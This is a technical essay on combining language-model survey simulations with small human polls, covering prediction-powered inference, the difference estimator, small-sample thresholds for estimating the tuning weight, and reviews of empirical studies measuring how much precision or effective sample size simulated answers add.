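Survey statisticians have worked with this kind of adjustment for half a century. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the PPI formula is identical, term by term, to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. In the older version, f comes from a statistical model that uses census or administrative records. The weighted version of PPI also has a predecessor, the generalized regression estimator, which uses the slope from a regression of the answers on the predictions in place of λ. For a mean, that slope is ρσ_Y/σ_f.

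Mozer argues that machine-learning researchers have not fully acknowledged this history. The original PPI paper did identify its estimator of the mean as the difference estimator, but only in its discussion of related work. Its main contribution was to extend the correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and to allow any predictor, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. Because the two estimators are equivalent for a mean, a pollster who only needs a percentage can use the methods survey statistics already has for stratified samples, unequal weights and the other complications of real polls.

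The two traditions differ on where the randomness comes from. Survey statisticians usually start from a fixed list of people and treat only the choice of whom to interview as random. If a union has 2,000 members and interviews 200 of them, the list is the whole population, so the average prediction for the list has no sampling error. The variance of the estimate at full weight is then Var(Y − f)/n multiplied by (1 − n/N), a factor of 0.9 here. The same factor applies to a poll without predictions. The PPI literature usually treats both the sample and the file as random draws from a larger population. When the file is many times larger than the sample, the two approaches give nearly the same margin of error.

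Social scientists also call the method a mixed subjects design. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose collecting answers from people and predictions from a language model in the same study, with the human answers as the gold standard. They define a "PPI correlation", which takes the place of ρ when the target is more complicated than a mean, and derive the effective sample size from it. Their design also covers experiments, where a simulator may be too high by 10 points for one message and by 4 for the other. Mozer shows that applying one average correction to both groups would then leave a 6-point error in the estimated effect, no matter how many people took part. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe free software that corrects each group with its own human answers and can give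 each group its own λ.

### How many people it takes to estimate the weight

So far we have assumed that the correlation is known, but in practice the pollster has to estimate λ from the same small human sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals", meaning intervals from human data alone. They proved this for large samples, where the error in λ becomes negligible, but the claim is false for small ones.

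The cost can be calculated exactly if the answers and predictions follow a joint normal distribution and the file is very large. Under that assumption, each answer is a straight-line function of the prediction plus an independent error with variance σ_Y²(1 − ρ²). Suppose that the pollster fits this line to the n people by least squares and uses its slope as λ. The corrected estimate then misses the truth for two reasons:

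- The errors of the n people do not average exactly zero. This contributes a variance of σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n, the same as when λ is known.
- The slope is wrong by some amount, and the formula multiplies that amount by the gap between the sample's and the file's average predictions. The variance of the slope's error is σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the n predictions from their own mean. The squared gap averages σ_f²/n, and for normal data 1/S averages 1/((n − 3)σ_f²), independently of the gap. Multiplying these together gives σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/(n(n − 3)).

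The two contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n × (n − 2)/(n − 3)

The human result has a variance of σ_Y²/n. The correction beats it only if (1 − ρ²)(n − 2) is less than n − 3, and rearranging this gives

ρ² > 1/(n − 2)

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, find the same threshold using λ as PPI++ defines it, with the variance of the predictions taken from the file and only the covariance taken from the human sample. The variance becomes σ_Y²/n × (n − (n − 2)ρ²)/(n − 1), which equals the human variance at that threshold. Comparing the two formulas shows that the least-squares slope gives the lower variance whenever the correction is worth making. Mani and colleagues also trace the threshold to a 1981 result by Lavenberg and Welch on reducing noise in computer simulations.

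They also study a version that avoids using the same people twice. The pollster splits the human sample in half, estimates λ in each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This is a simple case of cross-fitting, a general technique for setting a method's parameters on one part of the data and applying the method to another. Splitting the sample removes a small bias, but each λ comes from only n/2 people, so the threshold becomes ρ² > 1/(n/2 − 2).

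| People in the human sample | Minimum correlation, λ from the whole sample | Minimum correlation, λ cross-fitted in halves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

These thresholds are easy to meet, and falling short of them does little harm. With 100 people and completely useless predictions, estimating λ raises the variance by about 1%. A correlation just above the threshold brings almost no benefit, so the table shows where the correction stops doing harm, and making it worthwhile takes a higher correlation. Van Loon and Kanopka's guide says that any positive correlation helps, which is close enough to the truth for a survey of several hundred people.

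On real data, the correction can need a larger sample than the normal formula predicts. Mani and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of protein measurements with predictions from AlphaFold, a model of protein structure. The correlation was 0.81, so by the normal formula the correction should have started to help at 4 measurements, or 8 with cross-fitting. It actually took about 10 and 20. They also derive an exact formula for the cross-fitted version when data are not normal, which can be applied to yes/no answers. With the numbers of the worked example, it gives a standard error of 3.3 points, the same as when λ is known, so with 200 people, estimating λ adds too little error to change the rounded figure.

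The margin of error is a more serious problem in small samples. The usual formula treats the estimated λ as if it were known in advance, and it always gives a lower variance than the human data alone, even when the true variance is higher. An analyst who compares the two margins will therefore always conclude that the simulator helped. In the protein data with 20 measurements, the formula's intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Intervals from the measurements alone contained it more often, and cross-fitted intervals did about as well as those. The bias that cross-fitting removes matters much less, and would be about 0.02 points in the worked example.

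Other refinements are also limited by small samples. *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* (Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from studies that collect something easy to measure from everyone and something harder to measure from a few. Its estimates are never less efficient than those from the human data alone, however poor the predictions are, but this guarantee too is for large samples. With 20 or 30 people, it is more sensible to fix λ in advance at a cautious value, based on the simulator's record on similar questions. A fixed weight avoids the error that comes from estimating λ, and it helps as long as it is less than twice the best weight.

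### What has to be true of the sample and the file

The simulator's bias cancels only if the human sample and the file represent the same population. Suppose the 200 people are registered voters and the file covers all adults, for whom the predictions average 50%. With λ = 0.35, the estimate would be 46 + 0.35 × (50 − 58) = 43.2%. This is not an estimate of the voters' opinion, and it is an estimate of all adults' opinion only if several errors happen to cancel. The pollster should restrict the file to registered voters before averaging.

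Survey weights can align the human sample with the file when both were designed to represent the same population. Wei and Zhu apply the file's weights to its predictions and the survey's weights to the prediction errors measured in the human sample. The resulting estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, but it is no longer exactly unbiased when they are small. Neither weights nor predictions remove the bias when answers are missing because of what they would have been. Song and colleagues simulated this situation with data on American house prices, and every method gave biased estimates, including the one that used no predictions.

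The simulator also needs the same information, in the same form, about the people in both sources. For example, a pollster may know every respondent's party, which the census file does not record. If including party only in the respondents' profiles lowers their average prediction by 4 points, the estimate with λ = 0.35 will be 1.4 points too high, and more interviews won't reduce the error. Smaller mismatches, such as household income in one source and personal income in the other, or a model update between the two sets of predictions, cause the same kind of error. The safest procedure is to convert both sources to one format, mix the profiles, and run them through the same model and prompt.

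This requirement limits how good the predictions can be. A digital twin may predict a person's next answer better than a demographic profile does, but no census file contains the earlier answers that the twin needs. The relevant correlation is therefore the one the simulator achieves using only the traits in the file. A polling firm with a large panel has an advantage because it can use the panel as the file and give the simulator all of its members' earlier answers.

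Finally, the simulator must not be trained on the human answers used to correct it. If a pollster fine-tunes a model on the 200 people and then measures its errors on the same 200, the errors will look too small because the model has partly memorized the answers. Its errors on the file will be larger, and the correction will not remove them. When Song and colleagues reused training data this way on the house prices, the intervals became too narrow and missed the true value too often. Trying twenty prompts and keeping the one that best matches the 200 answers is a milder version of the same mistake.

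### Training on the human answers

The human answers are still useful as training data, though, because they are the only ones about the target question. Cross-fitting lets the pollster use them for both training and correction. The pollster divides the 200 people into five groups of 40, trains a predictor on four of the groups, and uses it to predict the answers of the fifth group and of everyone in the file. After five rounds, each with a different group held out, each of the 200 people has a prediction from a model trained without their answer, and each person in the file has five predictions to average. The correction then proceeds as before. Every step that uses the answers, including the choice of prompt and settings, has to happen inside the rounds. Otherwise, people's answers can influence the predictions made for them.

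The predictor in this procedure can be a small statistical model that takes the language model's answer as one of its inputs. *Generative Augmented Inference* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this idea. In PPI, the simulated answer has to approximate the human one, whereas Lu and colleagues use it as an input alongside the person's or question's other characteristics and determine from the human data how informative it is. This input doesn't have to be an answer to the question. In one version, it is a numerical summary of GPT-4o's written reasoning about its choice.

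To estimate a population share, this approach uses the usual formula with a learned prediction g in place of f. It takes the average of g over everyone and adds the average of (Y − g) among the people who answered. If the only input is a single yes/no prediction, this does no better than the tuning weight. The learned g can then take only two values, 60.8% and 25.5% in the worked example, and the estimate is again 45.3%. The approach can do better only when the input contains more information than a single yes or no, or when its meaning differs between kinds of people. For instance, a simulated yes might help predict the opinions of older people but not younger ones.

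Lu and colleagues tested the method on a survey in which 1,971 Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical Covid vaccines that differed in 11 attributes. They wanted to estimate how much each attribute mattered to people's choices. GPT-4o predicted the choices with 54% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. In repeated trials, the researchers combined a sample of 50 to 200 human choices with 1,000 choices for which they used only GPT-4o's predictions, then compared the resulting estimates with those from the full human dataset. The table gives the average percentage error, calculated with a constant in the denominator because some attributes had almost no effect.

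| Method | 100 human choices | 200 human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human data alone | 25.3% | 19.0% |
| PPI | 44.6% | 29.2% |
| PPI++ | 29.7% | 21.0% |
| Generative Augmented Inference | 17.5% | 16.6% |

PPI did badly, as one would expect when the predictions were barely better than guesses. PPI++ was also slightly worse than the human data alone, which fits the analysis of small samples above. It had to estimate how much weight to give very weak predictions, and estimating the weight added more error than the predictions removed. The samples were also smaller than the number of choices suggests, because each respondent made five choices, so 100 choices came from only 20 people.

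The success of the new method is harder to interpret. With 50 human choices, its error was 16.9%, almost the same as with 200. An estimate that gets its accuracy from human data should improve with four times as many choices. Lu and colleagues trained their predictor with a strong penalty on large coefficients, which pulls estimates toward zero and makes them more stable in small samples, whether or not the simulated answers contain any information. Some of the improvement probably comes from that penalty rather than from GPT-4o. Rerunning such a method without the simulated answers, and with everything else unchanged, would show what the simulator adds.

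## How much precision the correction has added in real surveys

With the best weight, a correlation of 0.7 between predictions and answers nearly doubles the effective sample size, while a correlation of 0.2 adds only 4%. Researchers have found correlations much closer to 0.2 on most questions in real surveys.

### Eighty-three questions and a census file

Wei and Zhu ran the largest test. They took 37 questions, mostly on opinions and well-being, from the 2022 General Social Survey, which interviewed 3,544 American adults, and another 46 from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey, which covers about 78,000 people. The auxiliary file was the American Community Survey, which has more than three million people in each of those two years. The predictors could use only traits recorded in both the survey and the auxiliary file, which include sex, age, race, marital status, education, occupation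 and income, but not political party.

Some predictions came from conventional statistical models, which combined regressions with random forests (averages of many decision trees). One version was trained on earlier years of the same surveys, with about 47,000 respondents for the opinion questions and more than six million records for health. Another was trained on the current survey by cross-fitting. The language models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, including a version of Qwen3 that Wei and Zhu fine-tuned on past answers. Some prompts also included 15 or 20 earlier respondents' answers to the same question.

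The table shows the average gain in effective sample size. The coefficient columns give the range across four regression coefficients. Each coefficient measures how answers differ by sex, age, education or race when the other three are held constant.

| Predictor | Health, means | Health, coefficients | Opinion, means | Opinion, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, past surveys | 12.2% | 5.6–8.3% | 7.5% | 1.3–2.7% |
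| Conventional, current survey | 9.8% | 3.8–5.8% | 6.5% | 1.0–2.1% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 0.3–0.7% | 2.8% | 1.3–3.3% |

The best language model was GPT-5-mini for health and a version of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering for opinions. The fine-tuned Qwen3 was not the best in either survey. Wei and Zhu chose the best model for each survey after seeing the results, so the bottom row slightly overstates how much language models help. A gain of 7.5% would reduce a poll's margin of error from 3 points to about 2.9, and a gain of 2.8% would reduce it to 2.96.

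The gains for some questions were much larger than average. In the health survey, the largest were 34% to 36%, for people's ratings of their own health, limits on their activities and minutes of vigorous exercise. In the General Social Survey, gains reached 21% to 23% for computer use, home ownership, social class and one policy opinion, whether marijuana should be legal. Gains were smallest for smoking frequency, the intensity of some mental health symptoms, and many social and political attitudes. When Wei and Zhu repeated the analysis for other survey years with the conventional model, the typical gain was 4% to 6% for mental health and mostly below 8% for political attitudes.

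The gains for regression coefficients are smaller because the regression already accounts for sex, age, education and race, so a prediction built largely from those traits adds little. It can help only through other traits, such as income or marital status, or through combinations of traits that the regression leaves out. A researcher measuring the gap between men and women should therefore expect a smaller gain than the same predictor gives for the national average.

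Wei and Zhu also tested the method against known answers by treating the whole health survey as the population and repeatedly drawing 10% of it. The weighted correction was almost unbiased, with a bias of at most 0.006 standard deviations on any question. The conventional model's predictions alone had a bias of up to 0.049, and a correction that used the human answers but ignored the survey weights had a bias of up to 0.104.

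In the same test, the correction reduced the standard error for days of muscle-strengthening exercise by 32%, which is equivalent to more than doubling the sample. A reduction that large requires a correlation of about 0.73 between the predictions and the answers, which is implausibly high for predictions based on demographic traits. Wei and Zhu left this question and two others about weekly exercise out of the averages in the table, and a survey planner should ignore those three results too.

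### When a language model matches a trained one

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes the comparison between conventional models and language models as deliberately asymmetric, because a conventional model learns from people's answers to the target question, while a language model is usually given only a profile and the question's wording. This difference hardly matters for a question that pollsters have asked for twenty years, since anyone can train a model on the past answers. But a language model has an advantage on a new question, because there are no past answers to train on.

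Wei and Zhu measured this advantage for self-rated health. GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.44, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's at 0.42. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. GPT-5-mini was therefore about as good as a conventional model trained on slightly fewer than 1,000 people. With the best weight, its predictions would raise the effective sample size by 24%, twice the gain from the model trained on 100 people.

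Self-rated health is a favourable example, however, because it is one of the most predictable questions in either survey and its links with age and income are familiar enough to appear often in a language model's training text. Across all the health questions, the best language model's average gain was only 2.6%.

### Surveys with 100 human answers

Krsteski and colleagues studied surveys with only 100 human answers, where extra precision would be most useful. The three questions were about how much people had eaten in a day (converted to calories), whether their standard of living was better than their parents' at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions. The food data came from a national nutrition survey with about 8,500 participants, and the data for the other two questions from Pew's panel, with fewer than 700 people each. The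 models were GPT-4o mini and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a Qwen2.5 model of similar size.

The researchers produced the simulated answers in four ways. In two, they gave the model either a demographic profile or a persona that another model had written from the person's earlier answers. In the other two, they fine-tuned models on either earlier waves of the same survey or the answers of various social groups to thousands of other Pew questions. The table gives averages over the three questions. The error is the distance from the true mean, as a percentage of that mean.

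| Source of the simulated answers | Error, no correction | Error, tuned λ | Effective sample size, λ = 1 | Effective sample size, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 56% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.0% |
| Persona from earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other Pew questions | 86% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.3% |

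Without correction, all four methods were worse on average than a baseline that used no language model. The baseline, which was off by 24%, used the previous day's intake for the food question and random answers for the other two. Correction removed most of the error, and some of the remaining error is ordinary sampling error from using 100 people.

The largest gain in precision, averaged over the four models, was 14%, for calories with personas. GPT-4o mini did best. With personas, it raised the effective sample size by 17.8% for calories and 15.7% for standard of living, but by only 3.8% for the Supreme Court question. Many other combinations gained about 1%, a gain the usual variance formula can produce in a sample of 100 even when the predictions are useless. On an extra question about how much people would have to be paid to join a risky vaccine trial, the gains were 0.8% to 1.8%.

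The Supreme Court result is the most disappointing because the profiles included party, which Krsteski and colleagues report had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers on its own. Using party as the prediction, with the best weight, would have raised the effective sample size by about 28%, even with a file of only 540 people. The best language model result was 6.5%. For calories and standard of living, the strongest single traits were sex and income, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.23, which would give gains of about 5%. GPT-4o mini roughly doubled those gains using the demographic profile.

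### Questions on which the best weight is zero

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) covers a broader range of questions. It is mainly about how to divide interviews between questions, but it also reports the correction's effect when every question gets the same number of interviews. It uses 68 questions from Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions and GPT-4o predicted their answers from detailed profiles. Another 133 questions came from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted answers from demographics and party registration.

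The researchers treated everyone in each dataset as the population, repeatedly drew small samples and corrected them with a tuned weight. Mean squared error fell by 3.6% in Twin-2K-500, equivalent to adding 37 people to a sample of 1,000, and by 1.5% in the political survey, equivalent to adding 15.

The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, so the predictions added no precision on about a third of all the questions. In Twin-2K-500, giving the predictions full weight would have increased the variance on 37 questions, made essentially no difference on 21, and reduced it on only 10.

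Accuracy was a poor guide to which questions would benefit from the correction. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4o was 76% accurate, by a measure based on the average distance between prediction and answer. People's own later answers matched their earlier ones with 82% accuracy. One group of questions tested anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to influence people's estimates. These questions ranked fourth of 14 groups for accuracy, yet the best weight was 0.01. A model can be close to most people by giving everyone roughly the average answer, but such predictions don't show whether the sample happens to contain too many people of one opinion.

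This happened on some of the most important political questions. Gemini gave nearly the same answer for every respondent when asked about the 2024 presidential vote or what the United States should do about Gaza. The profiles included party registration, so even a simple table of past votes by party would have separated the respondents better. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may discourage models from expressing partisan preferences. If so, prompting the model for probabilities, as Morris and colleagues did, might help.

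### Why most gains are small

The formula n/(1 − R²) puts these results on a common scale. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions account for, and with the best weight it equals the squared correlation between the predictions and the answers. The last column below shows the correlation that would produce each gain if the auxiliary file were very large.

| Questions and predictor | Gain in effective sample size | Implied correlation |
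|---|---|---|
| Health, conventional model (Wei and Zhu) | 12.2% | 0.33 |
| Opinion, conventional model (Wei and Zhu) | 7.5% | 0.26 |
| Three questions, personas (Krsteski and colleagues) | 6.9% | 0.25 |
| Behavioral questions, GPT-4o (Ye and Yoganarasimhan) | 3.7% | 0.19 |
| Opinion, GPT-5 (Wei and Zhu) | 2.8% | 0.17 |
| Political questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Ye and Yoganarasimhan) | 1.5% | 0.12 |

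Correlations this low are normal for demographic predictions of opinion, even when groups differ a lot. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy. The variance of all the answers is 0.25, and the 20-point gap between the groups accounts for only 0.1² = 0.01 of it, so R² is 4%. A predictor that knew both percentages exactly would raise the effective sample size by about 4%. With a 40-point gap, the gain would be 19%. Predictions based on group membership can't account for disagreement within a group, which is where most disagreement occurs.

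Wei and Zhu use R² values of 0.3 and 0.6 to illustrate how the correction could help with a significance test. Both are higher than any in their main results, where the best question's gain of 36% implies an R² of 0.26. In their example, a survey without predictions needs about 1,550 people to detect a small difference, and an R² of 0.3 reduces this to about 1,150. With the 7.5% average gain for opinion questions, the same test would still need about 1,440 people.

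### Would newer models or richer profiles help?

Most of these studies used small or older models, and newer ones will probably do better. But if the profile contains only census traits, there is a limit to how well any model can predict a person's answers, and a conventional model trained on tens of thousands of past answers is probably close to that limit. On the General Social Survey questions, such a model gained 7.5%. A much better language model might therefore close most of the gap between 2.8% and 7.5%, which would be valuable for new questions. It is unlikely to go far beyond 7.5% without more information about each person.

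Richer profiles could raise the limit itself. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, reports that context beyond demographics significantly improved language models' predictions of people's incomes and of how much they would need to be paid to give up various goods. Fine-tuning and retrieval, which adds relevant records to the prompt, helped further, while changing the prompting strategy made little difference. These results concern predictive accuracy, though, and in the twin data high accuracy often came with no gain in precision.

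Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtracted the average answer to each question from both the human answers and the predictions, then measured how much of the remaining variation between people the predictions explained. The gain in precision depends on this share. On the data from the earlier digital-twin study with 19 experiments, GPT-4.1 explained 2.2% of the variation using demographics and 4.4% using each person's full survey record. These shares correspond roughly to gains in effective sample size of 2.2% and 4.6%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 with the full record.

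The records contained more information than the language models extracted. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting, on the same records and on other people's answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variation, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, where the language model explained 5.3%. In principle, a predictor could explain far more. When the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation between them was stable. A predictor that captured all of it would multiply the effective sample size by about 2.6.

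The relevance of a person's description seems to matter more than its length. Most of the stable variation is in how a person differs from others on a particular question, and a general description contains little information about that. On ten questions about support for policies, the language model's predictions of these question-specific differences accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions about other subjects. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result. Reorganizing people's past answers into separate summaries improved predictions, and most of the improvement came from the summary of preferences and priorities.

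In the digital-twin data, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the part of its predictions that tracked individual people's views on particular questions fell by more than half. The model had become less useful for correction, though a researcher who checked only the distribution of answers would have concluded that it had improved.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether richer digital twins reduce the number of interviews needed. The researchers reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, since party should help predict those answers. Newer models and richer profiles improved some measures of performance but did not reliably reduce the number of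 people needed. The gains were often unstable with small human samples.

The figures in these studies all come from models older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, which Bang and colleagues used to predict overall percentages. Newer models may extract more from a long survey record, where the ridge regression shows room for improvement. But census microdata contain no such records, so a pollster relying on them would still be limited by how much demographics can predict.

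### Estimating the gain before fieldwork

A pollster can use past surveys on similar subjects to estimate the likely gain. The pollster first chooses ten or more questions that people have already answered, then runs the simulator on those people using only the traits in the auxiliary file. The questions should be as new to the model as possible. The pollster then calculates the correlation between predictions and answers separately for each question. A correlation across all the questions can be high simply because the model correctly predicts which questions tend to get higher answers.

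Past surveys need to be fairly large. A correlation estimated from 100 people has a standard error of about 0.1, so a true value of 0.17 is hard to distinguish from zero. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.03. A small pilot of the new survey is therefore a poor substitute for old data. In Twin-2K-500, Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that the variance remaining after correction hardly changed in relative terms between survey waves, which supports using an earlier wave to plan a later one.

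If the correlation between simulated and human answers to a question is r, the expected gain in effective sample size is r²/(1 − r²). For every 1,000 human interviews, this is equivalent to adding 10 more if r is 0.1, 99 if r is 0.3 and 190 if r is 0.4.

The pollster should convert each question's correlation to a gain before averaging, then do the same for a conventional model that uses the same traits. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) fits its conventional baselines to half of the respondents and scores them on the other half. These baselines range from a table of answers by demographic group to a random forest. If the conventional model does better and past answers to the target question exist, the pollster has little reason to use a language model alone.

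If an interview costs $20, a 3% gain on a survey of 1,000 people saves 30 interviews, or $600, which would not pay for many hours of matching a census file to the questionnaire. The matching may be worthwhile for a survey that asks fifty questions every month, because the pollster can reuse the matched file. A pollster can reasonably plan on a 3% gain when a language model answers new opinion questions from census traits alone. Unless the past questions show correlations of at least 0.3, the pollster should choose a human sample large enough to give the needed precision without the simulator.

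## Pooling a model's predicted result with a small poll

Matching a census file to a questionnaire takes a lot of work for a gain of about 3%. Pooling takes much less, since the pollster only has to average the model's predicted shares with the poll's result, treating the prediction as extra interviews. For a small poll, pooling can reduce the average error more than the person-level correction does, but some of the prediction's error stays in the estimate.

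### How many interviews a prediction is worth

Bang and colleagues measure a simulator by the number of random respondents whose sample result would be as accurate on average as the simulator's prediction. They add up the squared errors on all of a question's options. Let V be the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the options, where θ is the true share of people choosing each one. A 60/40 question has V = 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A random sample of n people has an expected total squared error of V/n.

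Let G be the simulator's own squared error, added over the options in the same way. Both V and G are averages over many questions, because nobody can judge a simulator from one. The simulator is as accurate as r people if G = V/r, so

r = V/G

Here r is a number of people, not a correlation. If a simulator typically misses by 9.8 percentage points on questions that split 60/40, then G = 2 × 0.098² = 0.0192 and r = 0.48/0.0192 = 25 people.

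Now suppose the prediction makes up a fraction s of the pooled estimate and the poll makes up the rest. The poll's sampling error is independent of the simulator's error and averages zero, so the two squared errors add without a cross term:

(1 − s)² × V/n + s² × V/r

This is smallest when s = r/(n + r). Substituting that weight gives V/(n + r), the expected squared error of a random sample of n + r people. The simulator doesn't have to be unbiased, because G already includes the squared bias. With 100 interviews and r = 25, the prediction gets a weight of 20%. If the poll finds 52% and the model predicts 60%, the pooled estimate is 53.6%.

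For a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size, because using the number of interviews would give the model too little weight.

A pollster has to estimate r from past questions and will get it somewhat wrong, so it is safer to guess low. If the true r is 25 and the poll has 100 people, the correct weight gives the precision of a poll of 125 people. Counting the model as 12.5 people still gives the precision of about 119. Counting it as 50 gives 112, and counting it as 75 gives 94, which is worse than ignoring the model. Bang and colleagues prove that any weight up to twice the correct one lowers the average error at every sample size, and that three times the correct weight raises the mean squared error by at most 12.5%.

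In a test with real surveys, they estimated each simulator's r on one set of surveys and used it on another. The estimates ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times the correct value, but pooling beat the human sample alone in all 128 combinations of simulator and survey, whether the sample had 5, 20 or 100 people. With 100 people, the median combination kept 86% of the gain that the correct r would have given.

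*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) defines a language model's "equivalent sample size" as the amount of training data that a conventional model would need to predict equally well. By a similar measure, GPT-5-mini was equivalent to almost 1,000 people for self-rated health in Wei and Zhu's data. Using that number as r would give the model far too much weight, because the number describes predictions for individuals.

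### What sixteen models were worth

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers on 961 older survey questions and 250 newer ones. The older questions came from seven survey programmes around the world. The newer ones came from polls that nine pollsters conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the developers had trained all the models. None of the models could search the web.

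| Source of the prediction | Worth on older questions | Worth on newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share for every option | 4 people | 5 people |
| Average result of other questions with the same options | 8 | 13 |
| Another population's result for the same question | 10 | 17 |
| Five small open models | 6–8 | 7–11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |
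| All sixteen models combined | 25 | 50 |

The second and third rows are simple baselines that use human answers from elsewhere, and they were available for only 101 and 24 of the newer questions, respectively. On the older questions, all five small open models did worse than copying another population's result, which is free if someone has published it. The best models did clearly better than the baselines, but they were only about as accurate as a poll of a few dozen people. THESEUS's average error of 6.6 points is in the same range, equivalent to a poll of about 37 people.

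The models did better on questions they could not have seen, but these newer polls came mainly from the United States and western Europe, where every model was more accurate. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and an international collection called GlobalOpinionQA, even Claude Fable 5.2 was worth only 13 to 17 people. Among the older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the widely published General Social Survey, probably because it had memorised results, but between 13 and 79 on the other six programmes. A pollster who estimated r from the General Social Survey would trust the model far too much on other surveys.

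Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy also varied between questions within a survey. For half of the older questions, its error was no larger than one would expect from a poll of 59 random people, and for a quarter of them, no larger than from a poll of 179. On average it was worth only 23 people, because the worst tenth of the questions produced 51% of the total squared error. In the weekly polls that Bang and colleagues also studied, the model was worth 75 people on questions that pollsters repeated from week to week, such as presidential approval, and 28 on questions that appeared once.

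### Why more models add so little

If the sixteen models made unrelated errors, their worths would add up to 207 people on the older questions. The best combination reached 25, only 2 more than Claude Fable 5.2 alone. Even that figure is slightly overstated, because Bang and colleagues chose the combination's weights on the same questions they scored it on.

If two equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their predictions multiplies the squared error by (1 + ρ)/2 and therefore the worth by 2/(1 + ρ). Two models worth 20 people each would be worth 40 together if their errors were uncorrelated, but about 22 if the correlation were 0.8. Correlations between GPT and Claude models of similar strength ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, even though different companies developed them. When one model is weaker, the combination usually gains even less, because the weaker model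 tends to repeat the stronger one's errors and add some of its own. Across all 120 pairs, the median gain over the stronger model was 2.7%. Running the same model twice and averaging the results gained 1% to 3%.

Bang and colleagues suggest that the models share errors because they draw on much the same public record and lack the same information. If so, models that search the web or learn from unpublished surveys might not share those errors, but the study did not include any such models.

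Shared errors also make agreement between models poor evidence of accuracy. The two strongest models' predictions were much closer to each other than to the human results. When Claude Fable 5.2 missed an option's share by more than 5 points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

### Adding real answers to the prompt

Correlated errors are useful when the same model predicts two related questions and the human answer to one of them is known. Suppose a model predicts that 45% of voters like one senator and 50% like another, and a poll finds that 52% like the first. Adding the predicted 5-point difference to the poll result gives an estimate of 57% for the second. Any error the two predictions share cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

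If the two errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the squared error of this estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the original prediction. At a correlation of 0.8, the prediction's worth rises by a factor of 2.5, whereas adding a second model whose errors are equally correlated with the first's would raise it by 11%. Below a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment adds more error than it removes.

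A capable model can make such adjustments itself if the prompt contains the real results. Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from five weekly Economist/YouGov polls of American voters. Without any real results, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were worth 31 people. This rose to 39 when the prompt included the results of three other questions from the same survey, to 45 with ten questions, and to 50 with half the survey (about 29 questions). Adding the predictions of twelve other models instead of real results raised it to 33. The gain from real results was larger for population subgroups.

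Much of the improvement came from closely related questions. For 61 questions, the prompt included another item from the same set, such as the favorability of a different politician, and the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's predictions rose from 23 to 125. For the other 185, the gain was 28%. A pollster whose questions cover unrelated topics can expect a gain closer to 28%.

The simulator made better use of the real answers than simple formulas did. In one split of the weekly polls, its predictions were worth 54 people when its prompt included the answers. Adjusting its original predictions arithmetically made them worth at most 38, and using a statistical model trained to correct them made them worth 34. The same statistical model was worth only 9 without the simulator's predictions, so the real answers were of little use on their own.

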